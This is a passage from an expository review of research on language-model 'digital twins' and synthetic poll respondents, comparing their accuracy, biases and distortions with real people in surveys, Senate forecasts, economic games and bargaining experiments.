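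Peng's team, which is mostly at Columbia University and includes Toubia, then invited the same people to join new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods. For each of the 1,784 people who took part, the team gave GPT-4.1 a prompt containing that person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters in all, and asked it to answer the new questions as that person, allowing for human "cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases".

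To see how much the personal data helped, they ran the same questions with less information.

| Information given to the model | Individual-level accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers score 0.629, so the model's accuracy of 0.748 is a modest improvement. The model achieved 88 per cent of that improvement without any information about the person. Adding hundreds of the person's own answers to the demographic details raised accuracy by 0.002, which was not statistically significant.

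Members of the panel reproduced their own answers to some of the original questions with an accuracy of 0.817, which is the nearest thing to a ceiling. An accuracy of 0.748 is 92 per cent of that figure, but random answers would get 77 per cent on the same measure. The original Twin-2K-500 study reported a similar score of 88 per cent for twins with a raw accuracy of 0.72, but did not compare them with a model given only demographics.

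### Why accuracy and correlation differ

Suppose people answer 2, 3 and 4 equally often on a five-point scale. A twin that always answers 3 is off by one point for two thirds of them and right for the rest. Its average error is 0.67 points out of a possible 4, so its accuracy is 0.83. But its answers don't distinguish between people, because it gives everyone the same one.

Conversely, if the twins of those people answered 3, 4 and 5, they would have a perfect correlation but an accuracy of only 0.75.

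The two measures diverged widely for one of the study's outcomes, people's ratings of how little control they felt they had. Replacing demographics with the full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The personal data helped the model identify who felt less in control than others, but did little to bring its answers closer to theirs.

Most correlations were much weaker. The average of 0.197 is similar to the correlation between height and intelligence, and accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Twins did better on questions about cognition and technology, and worse on those about politics or with a socially desirable answer.

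The twins' group averages were also poor, typically missing the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking about ten people would give an equally good estimate. In some cases the group results were more accurate. In a study of online advertising, the twins as a group ranked advertising practices much as people did, even though individual twins' views on privacy had almost no correlation with their counterparts' views.

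### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identify five ways in which twins misrepresent people. One, which they call insufficient individuation, is that twins stay too close to the model's default answers. Twins' answers also varied less than people's, a fault known as under-dispersion, in 154 of the 164 outcomes. For example, nearly all the twins said that their father had only finished high school.

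The average twin's answers were closer to those of a model with no personal data (a difference of 17.5 per cent of the scale) than to the real person's answers (25.2 per cent). Part of the difference from the real person is unavoidable, since even people's own earlier answers would be off by about 18 per cent.

Because twins' answers vary less than people's, experimental effects measured in standard deviations can also look larger than they are. Suppose a message moves the average answer of both people and twins by 3 points on a 100-point scale. If the standard deviation is 20 points among people and 10 among twins, the effect is 0.15 standard deviations for people and 0.30 for twins.

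Another distortion is stereotyping. Twins' answers were closer to those of a model given only the person's demographics (a gap of 13.2 per cent) than to the person's own. In a study of hidden fees, for instance, the twins of liberal participants supported government regulation more strongly than the participants did.

Twins were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes, strong political views, or unusually high or low religious attendance, a pattern Peng's team calls representation bias. Under-dispersion may partly explain the lower accuracy for people with strong views, because a twin that answers near the middle of the scale will be furthest from people at the ends.

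The twins were also biased towards certain opinions. They agreed more often than their human counterparts that people are fair and can be trusted, and were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring algorithms and found targeted advertising less intrusive. So a company that used twins to test reactions to a hiring algorithm would probably underestimate how many applicants would object.

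The remaining distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins knew far more than the people they copied about what hidden fees were for, and more often chose the answer that a numerate person ought to give. The personal data included each person's cognitive test results, but the model still didn't reproduce people's ignorance and mistakes.

### New and well-known biases

Three of the studies tested whether twins would reproduce human biases. In the attraction effect, more people choose A over B when a third option is added that is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B. Peng and colleagues wrote new choices between printers, televisions and phone plans to test this. The 501 participants showed the effect, but their twins did not. The researchers also tested the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it falls between two extremes. Neither people nor twins showed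 it overall, although people who took longer to choose did.

The second study tested defaults, the options people get if they do nothing. The researchers gave 600 participants a famous organ donation experiment in its original wording and a slightly altered version of an experiment on green energy. People chose the green supplier more often when it was the default, but the default had no significant effect on their twins. In the organ donation experiment, the default had no significant effect on people but a large one on their twins. When the form made everyone a donor unless they objected, 61 per cent of people and 88 per cent of twins remained donors.

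In a third study, the researchers reminded people about accuracy before asking which entertainment headlines they would share. Earlier research on political news had found that such reminders made people favour true headlines over false ones. In this study the reminders had no reliable effect on the 1,003 participants, but the participants' twins responded as the earlier research would predict.

"Hyper-rational" describes only some of the twins' mistakes. They failed to show human biases in the new choices, but in the famous organ donation experiment they showed a stronger bias than people did. Peng and colleagues think the model had learned that experiment's result from its training data. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the two default experiments also covered different topics.

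Twins predicted individual choices somewhat better than these results suggest. They correctly predicted 69 per cent of people's choices between energy suppliers, even though they missed the effect of the default. For organ donation they were right 58 per cent of the time, which is slightly worse than predicting "donor" for everyone, since 59 per cent of people chose to be donors.

People who use twins may not be able to tell when the twins will fail. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly academics, managers and students, to forecast five treatment effects for both humans and twins. The uncertainty range around their average forecast included the real effect all five times for humans but only twice for twins.

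### Responses to emotion

Another of the studies tested whether twins respond to emotional prompts as people do. Some of its 1,000 participants wrote about a time they felt grateful, while a comparison group described their morning routine. Others wrote about a situation they couldn't control, and their comparison group wrote about one they could. The participants' twins did the same tasks.

Writing about gratitude raised people's ratings of their own gratitude by 0.81 points on a seven-point scale, and their twins' ratings by 1.33. Writing about a lack of control raised ratings of that feeling by 0.32 points for people and 1.00 for twins. People's smaller increase in gratitude may be partly a ceiling effect, because people in the control group already rated their gratitude at 5.19, compared with 4.34 for twins. A ceiling effect can't explain the larger gap for lack of control, where people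 and twins both started at about 2.8.

The exaggeration didn't appear in every measure. Writing about gratitude had no significant effect on how much sympathy either people or twins expressed for those hurt by tariffs.

### Changing the model

Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's earlier answers, but none significantly improved on GPT-4.1's poor results. The best result came from setting GPT-4.1's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. This raised the correlation to 0.232 and accuracy to 0.752.

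Twins based on Centaur, the version of Llama trained on choices from psychology experiments, were more accurate than those based on the original Llama but less accurate than those based on GPT-4.1. Adding a summary of each person's data improved the correlations for both Centaur and Llama. Centaur may have been at a disadvantage because it was trained on one question at a time and wasn't taught to use personal profiles, whereas the twins had to answer whole surveys from such profiles.

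### Interviews with 1,000 people

The most favourable evidence comes from a project that interviewed people instead of relying only on questionnaires. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The first version of the study became known for claiming that its simulations were 85 per cent accurate on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as the people themselves did when they answered again two weeks later. On the same measure, simulations based on demographics scored about 70 per cent.

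The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and gives the raw scores:

| Method | Exact answers correct (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0 |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3 |
| Demographics | 60.4 |
| Interview | 69.4 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8 |
| People's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 |

Predictions from demographics were hardly more accurate than predicting the most common answer for everyone. Using the interview and survey together closed two thirds of the gap between that rule's accuracy and how consistently people repeated their own answers, a much better result than in the Columbia study.

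The two studies' accuracy figures aren't directly comparable. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on this survey, while Peng's team gave partial credit for close answers. Park's 72.8 per cent is therefore more impressive than Peng's slightly higher 0.748.

Studies also calculate correlations differently. Peng and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same question, whereas the first version of Park's study compared one person's answers to different questions. The second method can give a generic twin a high correlation. Suppose most people answer 5, 3 and 1 to three questions, and one person answers 5, 2 and 1. A twin that predicts the usual answers for everyone has a correlation of 0.96 with that person, even though its predictions show nothing about how that person differs from others.

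But scoring can't explain the whole gap. Rich personal data raised accuracy by 12 percentage points over demographics in Park's study and by only 0.2 points in Peng's, probably mainly because the questions were different. Attitudes on one social issue often go with attitudes on others. Park's team also removed questions that overlapped with the interviews, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Someone's views on religion and family tell us much less about whether they would share a joke headline.

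The latest version also checked for the distortions that Peng's team had found. Simulations based only on demographics agreed with a generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and with the real person 61 per cent of the time. With the interview and survey, these figures were 64 and 73 per cent, so the simulation was closer to the person than to the generic simulation. The standard deviation was also closer to the human one, at 87 per cent of it compared with 70 per cent for the simulations based only on demographics.

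The gaps in accuracy between education and income groups also shrank, and were no larger than the gaps in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers. This suggests that some of the representation bias in Peng's study may come from inconsistent answers, which no twin could predict.

The interview and survey data did not make the model's predictions less hyper-rational. Participants also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with someone else. When the model had their interview and survey answers, its average error in predicting their choices was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 when it had only their demographics and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. For forecasting irrational decisions, the failure to improve predictions in these games matters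 more than the interviews' success in helping the model predict survey answers.

### What twins are good for

The strongest argument for twins is that they can answer a question before any person has, while a conventional statistical model must first be trained on people's answers to it. Peng and colleagues compared the twins with XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. They trained it on some participants' answers to a new question and the same personal data that the twins had, then used it to predict the other participants' answers.

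XGBoost needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation, and even with 650, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The personal data therefore seems to contain only limited information about how people will answer these questions, which would partly explain the twins' low correlations.

The advantage was smaller for accuracy, where XGBoost matched the twins with data from about 75 people. For estimating the average answer, the twins did only as well as a sample of about ten people. A company that wants to know which members of its panel would be most interested in a new product could therefore use twins instead of a fairly large survey. If it wants to know how interested they are on average, it would do better to ask a few dozen of them.

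Twins require a lot of data about each person, but perhaps less than these studies collected. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy on the social survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

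## Synthetic polls

In the fairest test so far, on US Senate races in 2026, synthetic respondents were less accurate than ordinary polls, even though polling should suit them better than most tasks. Unlike a digital twin, a synthetic poll only has to get the totals right, so its errors about individuals can cancel out.

Real polls are getting harder to run, so pollsters want an alternative. Only about 0.5 to 2 per cent of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts, according to *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026). Some published polls already include synthetic answers. *AI polls are fake polls* describes a poll in which the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to 373 real respondents, so nearly a quarter of the sample was artificial.

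### Early results

In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, descriptions of thousands of people who had answered the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The model predicted how each person had voted between 2012 and 2020. Its predictions were right 90 per cent of the time, according to the summary in Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*

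Most Americans who identify with a party vote for it, so a description that includes someone's party makes their vote easy to predict. The model may also have read about how different groups voted in some of these elections, which is a form of contamination.

In a more sceptical 2024 study, James Bisbee and colleagues found that synthetic answers to the same survey varied far less than real ones, and that the same prompt gave different results over three months. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (2026), Shor, Kennedy and Austin add that the synthetic answers in Bisbee's study matched the overall percentages but not the real links between people's characteristics and their opinions. The answers also got worse without details of party and ideology.

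Results that change between runs are a serious problem for polling, which often aims to detect small changes in opinion. A pollster might report a shift in public opinion when only the model had changed. Shor and colleagues compared 18 models with a large US survey and also found that listing the same details about each person in a different order could move estimated public opinion by 10 points or more.

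### Forecasting Senate races

Verasight's test in 2026 avoided contamination by forecasting elections that had not yet happened. It covered 14 competitive Senate races, and worked as follows:

1. Verasight started from a table of 21 million combinations of personal characteristics, adjusted to match the 2024 election result and recent figures on how many people identify with each party.
2. It drew 1,000 personas for each state from this table.
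3. It used OpenAI's GPT-6-sol to estimate the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate.
4. It froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and later compared them with preliminary results.

The comparison used the margin between the two main parties, so a 52–48 result is a margin of 4 points. The typical error in the table is the square root of the mean squared error, so large errors get more weight.

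| | Synthetic forecast | Polling average from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The difference of one winner means little, since a single close race could reverse it. The errors in the margins are more informative, and they have two parts:

`typical error² = average lean² + (spread of errors around that lean)²`

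The spread is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, for the synthetic forecast and about 5.1 points for the polls. Without any overall lean in either forecast, the polls' advantage would have shrunk from 1.9 points to 0.9. Both forecasts were five weeks old by election day, so a late shift towards the Democrats could explain part of the lean they shared.

Some of the synthetic forecast's accuracy probably came from the table of personas rather than from GPT-6, because the table already matched the 2024 result and states tend to vote much as they did in the previous election.

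The synthetic voters were least accurate for young people, independents who lean toward neither party, and people who did not vote in 2024. Past votes and party loyalty are least helpful for predicting these groups, which are also among those a campaign would most like to understand.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in synthetic polls doing badly. It froze the forecasts, so it could not adjust them to fit the result, but it chose the method, and another company might have built a better one.

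University researchers tried a different method but did no better. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave their personas life stories, memories of major events and, in some cases, news to read. In the 2026 House elections, these personas favoured the Democrats by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The extra details moved the estimate in the right direction, towards the Democrats, but much too far. Verasight's forecast leaned towards the Republicans, so no standard correction would fix both.

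### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Elections are among the easiest subjects for a synthetic poll because so much has been written about who votes for whom. Earlier in 2026, the same Verasight team, Morris and colleagues, tested a wider range of questions. They built 1,000 synthetic adults from census records, used about 15,000 real interviews to estimate each one's politics, and asked GPT-5.4 for the probability of each answer to 16 questions.

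The average error was 6.6 percentage points per answer, but it varied a great deal by question:

| Question | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Which party to support for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of Donald Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| The federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The first two errors are close to the difference expected between two real polls of 1,000 people. Pollsters have asked those questions thousands of times, and the answers closely track party affiliation. The US operation in Venezuela took place after the model's training data ended. An earlier test by the same team had an average error of 14.5 points across 52 questions, most of them about nonpolitical subjects such as health care and technology.

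This limits the commercial case for synthetic polls. They are least accurate on new questions, where a client has the most reason to pay for an answer, and do best on questions that many real polls already cover. Increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 synthetic adults barely helped, reducing the average error from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points, although it made forecasts about gambles too rational. It may have helped here because the model was reasoning about the person's party, past votes and news sources, from which many political opinions follow, rather than calculating which answer was best.

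### Errors by demographic group

Synthetic polls can be much less accurate for groups than for the whole population. In Morris and colleagues' test, the average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The error for the whole population was only 6.6 points because overstated support in one group partly cancelled understated support in another.

The Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, reached a similar conclusion in September 2026 after testing whether digital twins could reproduce the results of its high-quality polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twins were poor at estimating public opinion overall and especially poor for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look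 almost universal, according to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the same report. Pew, whose work depends on surveying people, as Verasight's does, says that speaking to the public is essential to measuring public opinion.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) reported a broader test, which compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models answered as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment. Their answers were less accurate than using each survey's overall average for every group.

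Suppose 48 per cent of men and 52 per cent of women support a policy. Predicting the average of 50 per cent for both groups is wrong by 2 points for each. A model that predicts 40 per cent for men and 60 per cent for women correctly predicts that women are more supportive, but it exaggerates the difference so much that it is wrong by 8 points for each group, which is less accurate than predicting the average for both.

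This baseline is demanding because nobody knows a survey's average without running the survey. A model can also do worse than the baseline by getting the overall level wrong, even if it predicts the differences between groups perfectly. But Ratto also found that the models rarely identified which groups differed most. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

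People with rare combinations of characteristics are even harder to predict. Shor and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially for groups such as Black Republicans. This undermines one of the main arguments for synthetic respondents, that they could stand in for people who are hard to reach. Real polls are also weak on small groups, but they report a margin of error, which shows how uncertain the results are.

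### Why differences look too large or too small

Pew found that synthetic polls exaggerated differences between groups, whereas Verasight's Senate test found that they understated them. Verasight's synthetic voters got the direction of most differences right, with a correlation of 0.79 with a real poll. The two results are compatible because the way a model is asked can produce either error.

Suppose a model estimates that 60 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans support a policy. If researchers ask for each persona's most likely answer, every Democrat will say yes and every Republican will say no. The gap between the parties grows from 20 points to 100, and no persona disagrees with its own party. Answers can therefore vary too little within groups, as in Bisbee's study, and differ too much between them.

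Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for probabilities instead, but a model with an uncertain estimate of how much party matters may give figures closer to 50 per cent, such as 55 and 45, which shrinks the gap to 10 points.

Verasight's studies fit this pattern. In the first, Verasight asked GPT-4o mini for single answers. On a question about zoning rules for new homes, the synthetic answers overstated both support and opposition and included almost no "don't knows". Futurism reported that the model also overstated Black respondents' disapproval of Trump by 15 points. In the later studies, Verasight asked for probabilities, and the synthetic answers for Democrats and Republicans were too close to an even split.

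The way of asking isn't the whole explanation, because the later method didn't make Black voters, young people or college graduates look too evenly divided. The error for the parties may come partly from Morris and colleagues using separate statistical models to estimate their synthetic adults' party, ideology and past vote. Some "Republicans" therefore probably had other traits more typical of Democrats.

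Accuracy also depends on what the poll asks about. Shor and colleagues found that models rely heavily on stereotypes about the parties and use other characteristics much less accurately. In Ratto's study, models exaggerated some differences by education, sex and race, but erased differences in people's experiences, such as whether they could access services. A model can guess a group's politics from what people write about the group, but people have probably written less about how often its members fail to get a doctor's appointment.

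### Stable answers that are wrong

Better methods can largely prevent results from changing between runs. Steffen Jahn and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, using both people and synthetic respondents from ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research centre's summary of the study, gives the share of consistency checks that each method passed. Generating all respondents from a single prompt scored 0.59. Creating a varied set of personas first and then expanding it into a larger sample scored 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 for people.

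But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic samples, and the more stable methods improved it much less. A company that ran the best synthetic survey three times would get nearly the same answer each time, and could easily take this as a sign that the answer was right. Repeating a survey of people is a useful check because each new sample includes different people, but repeating a synthetic survey uses the same model and so repeats its mistakes.

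Researchers can find such mistakes only by asking some real people, whose answers can also correct the model's predictions, as they can in simulated experiments. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes this approach as especially attractive for new survey questions.

### What polls can show about irrational decisions

Even a perfect synthetic poll would reveal little about irrationality, because most opinions have no correct answer. Accepting a bad bet can be judged against the standard of expected value, but no such standard applies to opposing statehood for Washington, DC. The Senate forecasts therefore test whether a model can predict who supports whom, not whether it can predict loss aversion or the way people distort probabilities.

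Polls can reveal mistaken beliefs and ignorance, which often lead to bad decisions. The synthetic respondents did badly at this, as shown by their large error on awareness of events in Venezuela and their missing "don't know" answers. Polls can also reveal framing effects if the pollster runs an experiment, giving two random halves of the sample different wordings of the same question.

What a poll's totals can't show is whether individuals have inconsistent preferences. Suppose three equal groups of voters rank three policies:

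- The first group prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

A group's majority preferences can be intransitive even when every voter ranks the options consistently. For example, two thirds of voters may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A synthetic poll could reproduce all three percentages with simulated voters who are each consistent, or with voters whose own preferences are intransitive.

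To tell these apart, a researcher needs each person's answers to all three questions, but language models predict individuals' answers less accurately than totals. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), conventional machine-learning programs trained on real answers predicted individual respondents' answers better than any of the four synthetic samples.

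## Games and negotiations

In a game, each player's gain depends on what the others do, so a forecaster has to work out what a player expects the others to choose. Predicting responses to gambles and polls doesn't require this. In unfamiliar games, language models often choose differently from people, although human data can correct much of the difference. In bargaining, models have matched people's total gains while behaving quite differently. Telling models what the other side wants has not reliably got them better deals.

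### The money request game

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a game that Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives a bonus of 20 shekels.

The safe choice is 20. But a player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Economists call these steps levels of reasoning, with 20 as level 0, 19 as level 1 and 17 as level 3.

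The usual standard of rational play is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Here, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with fixed probabilities. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, set these probabilities beside the choices of the 108 students in the original study:

| Amount requested | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
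|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (per cent) | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Students (per cent) | 13 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |

By this standard the students were irrational, but their most popular choice, 17, was also the most profitable. Since 30 per cent of them asked for 18, a player who asked for 17 would have earned 17 + 0.30 × 20 = 23 shekels on average, compared with 20.2 for asking for 19 and about 20.3 for following the equilibrium strategy.

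Gao and colleagues had eight models play the game 1,000 times each in early 2024. Nearly all the advanced ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, asked for 19 or 20. GPT-3.5 was the exception, and its answers were more spread out than people's. Most of the models reasoned fewer steps ahead than people did, whereas models' forecasts about gambles had been too rational. Some also misread the rules. The Claude models sometimes explained their choices as if the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more.

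Gao and colleagues tried several ways of making the answers more human. Asking for step-by-step reasoning barely changed the largest models' choices. Adding the demographic details of 143 real participants did not make the answers more varied. When the prompt included examples of other players' choices, the models mostly copied them, whether those choices were common or rare. Giving GPT-4 the original research paper brought its answers closer to the students', but they were still clearly different.

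Only a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on the choices and reasons from the original study matched the students, and it was reproducing answers from its training data. Centaur, which was trained on millions of choices from other experiments, gave varied answers but did not match people.

Contamination may explain why models did better in more famous games. In the beauty contest, players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, and earlier studies found that models reasoned at least as deeply as people. Gao and colleagues asked models to recite the rules of the beauty contest and the money request game. The models recited the beauty contest's rules correctly 75 to 100 per cent of the time, but almost never did so for the money request game. This fits the idea that they were recalling how people play the beauty contest, though a comparison of two games can't establish it.

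The models were also playing the game rather than predicting people's choices, so a model that picks 19 might still be able to predict that most people pick 17 or 18.

### Prompts that describe how people reason

Manning and Horton got much closer to human play by telling the model how people reason. They wrote ten prompts, most of them describing players who think a certain number of steps ahead, and had GPT-4o play the game under each. A program then looked for the mixture of prompts that came closest to the students' choices:

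`predicted share for a choice = sum over prompts of (weight × share of that choice under the prompt)`

The best mixture gave a 47 per cent weight to players prompted to think one to three steps ahead, and 34 per cent to players prompted to think anywhere from zero to five steps ahead. Without these prompts, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87 per cent of its games.

A close fit to the students proves little, because the program chose the weights to produce that fit. Manning and Horton show this with a set of deliberately silly prompts, such as "You always pick 17". A mixture of these matched the students perfectly but was useless in a game with numbers from 1 to 10. By contrast, the prompts about reasoning reduced the error of GPT-4o's predictions by 53 to 73 per cent in four new games with 955 people.

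In a larger test, Manning and Horton guarded against contamination by defining the whole set of scenarios in advance. They varied the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rules for winning it, which produced 883,320 possible games. They drew 1,500 at random and had about three people play each one. On average, the mixture gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o without the prompts, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium.

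The mixture gave people's choices only 1.22 times as much probability as random guessing, which treats every number as equally likely. In a game with ten options, that is like giving the number a player chose a 12 per cent chance instead of 10. These figures also imply that plain GPT-4o did worse than random guessing, because it put too much of its probability on a few choices. Some of these games may be hard to predict, and three players per game are too few to show how well a perfect forecaster would do.

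### How predictable are strategic choices?

There is a much better estimate of how well a forecaster can do in simpler games. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 games for *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. In each game, two players each had two options and a table showing what both would earn from every combination. The researchers never paired players with the same opponent twice in a row and showed them no results until the end, so the data show how people play a game the first time they see it.

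A neural network trained on most of the games predicted the share of people choosing each option in the rest, and accounted for 92 per cent of the variation between games. The Nash equilibrium accounted for 22 per cent, and its squared error was nearly twice that of random guessing. Like a reasoning model's forecasts about gambles, the equilibrium often predicts that everyone will choose the same option when real people choose different ones.

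Zhu and colleagues then looked for what the network had learned. They started from the two-option version of the formula that psychologists use to infer preferences from choices, with a parameter η added:

`P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η × (expected utility of A − expected utility of B)))`

The parameter η measures how consistently people choose the better option. If A is worth 5 points more than B, 88 per cent of people choose A when η is 0.4, but only 62 per cent do when it is 0.1. Theories of games normally use one value of η for every game. Accuracy rose substantially when Zhu and colleagues let η vary between games, because people make more mistakes in complicated ones. With this and similar changes, the formula achieved 97 per cent of the network's improvement over random guessing.

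People's strategic choices are therefore quite predictable in games of this kind, at least in terms of the percentage of people who make each choice. But the network is not a language model, and it learned from tens of thousands of human choices. It also takes only a table of eight payoffs as input, so it can't predict choices in the money request game. A language model's main advantage here is that it can take the rules of almost any game in words.

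### Deciding whether to trust advice

People often deal with the same person repeatedly, and learn whether to trust them. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2023), in *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, studied this with a mobile game about hotels. Each round works as follows:

1. An expert, played by a simple program, sees seven real reviews of a hotel from Booking.com, along with their scores.
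2. The expert sends the player the text of one review, without its score.
3. The player decides whether to go to the hotel or stay at home.
4. The player earns a point for going to a good hotel, with an average score of at least 8, or for avoiding a bad one. The expert gains whenever the player goes.

Each game lasts ten rounds, and the experts follow different rules. A greedy expert always sends the best review, while an honest one sends the best review of a good hotel and the worst review of a bad one. The data set contains about 87,000 decisions by 245 people, each of whom played against six of the 12 experts.

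In a follow-up paper, *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) asked whether simulated players could replace people as training data. They had five language models play the game with short personas, such as an optimist or someone who cares about location. They then trained a small neural network on the simulated decisions and tested it on 100 real people.

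| Training data | Accuracy on new people (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Simulated players who consider only the review's tone | 76.6 |
| 110 real people | about 78 |
| 4,096 players simulated by Qwen-2-72B | 79.1 |
| Players simulated by Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning on the 110 people | 80.1 |

For comparison, always predicting that the player would go to the hotel would be right about 58 per cent of the time.

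Predictors trained on simulated players beat those trained on real people only when there were many more simulated players. With 256 simulated players, the predictor was still slightly worse than one trained on 110 real people. Of the five models tested, only Qwen produced data that beat the human data. A predictor trained on data from Llama 3 8B before fine-tuning was right only 72 per cent of the time, worse than predicting from tone alone.

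Predictors trained only on simulated play were also worse calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities matched less closely how often the predicted choices happened. Adding the real players' decisions to the fine-tuned model's data left accuracy at 80.1 per cent but nearly halved the calibration error, from 0.15 to 0.08. Calibration matters to anyone using the probabilities themselves, for example to estimate bookings.

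### Past experience and tone

A glowing hotel review should carry less weight if the expert's last two recommendations turned out badly. Shapira and colleagues found that simulated players were most useful as training data when they reacted to such experiences as people do. They grouped decisions by what had happened in the previous two rounds and compared how often people and simulated players went to the hotel. The models closest to people on this measure produced the best predictors. When the researchers grouped decisions by the review's score instead, the models closest to people produced the worst predictors.

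These correlations are weak evidence because they come from only five models, but an experiment supports the first one. When Shapira and colleagues limited a fine-tuned model's memory to the last one or two rounds, predictors trained on its play became less accurate.

Most of the gain in accuracy still comes from the tone of the reviews. Using tone alone raises accuracy from about 58 to 76.6 per cent, and the best simulated players without fine-tuning add only 2.5 points to that. Past experience adds information about how far to trust the tone. Against the honest expert, whose reviews always reflect the hotel's quality, the predictor based on tone was more accurate than the ones trained on data from people and from Qwen.

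Shapira and colleagues found a similar benefit from simulated data in a second game, in which a seller recommends products to a buyer in free text over 20 rounds. Predictors trained on 1,024 games between language models forecast human buyers' decisions better than predictors trained on 72 games with human buyers. The test covered only 90 human games, and the buyers accepted nearly all the offers.

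### Similar gains, different bargaining

In bargaining, both sides make offers, so there is more behaviour for a model to mispredict. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and specially written programs in a trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value, between 10 cents and a dollar, for every other colour. If one player values blue at 20 cents and another at 90, the first can give the second a blue chip in exchange for a green one, and they gain 30 and 40 cents respectively.

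Each player proposes three trades, and the others accept or reject them. The 216 human participants kept their gains as real money. Qian and colleagues then gave the same starting positions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents are programs that estimate how much the other players value each chip and update the estimates after every trade or refusal. For example, if a player refuses to give a green chip for a blue one, the program estimates that blue is worth less than 50 cents to that player.

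In the version of the game with three colours of chip, people achieved 59 per cent of the largest possible total gain, and language models achieved up to 62 per cent. Bayesian agents did best, achieving 74 to 80 per cent across all versions of the game. GPT-4o did about as well as people, and Gemini did worse.

The similar totals came from different behaviour. GPT-4o made cautious offers that gave a lot to the other side, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted them. People made offers that looked fairer, but other people rejected them more often. The Bayesian agents made selfish offers that were often refused. A company simulating a marketplace with GPT-4o might therefore forecast the total gains from trade correctly but badly underestimate how many offers people would turn down.

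Qian and colleagues had each type of player bargain only with others of the same type, so the study can't show whether GPT-4o's generosity would lose it money against people or earn some back through quicker agreement.

### How people and models make concessions

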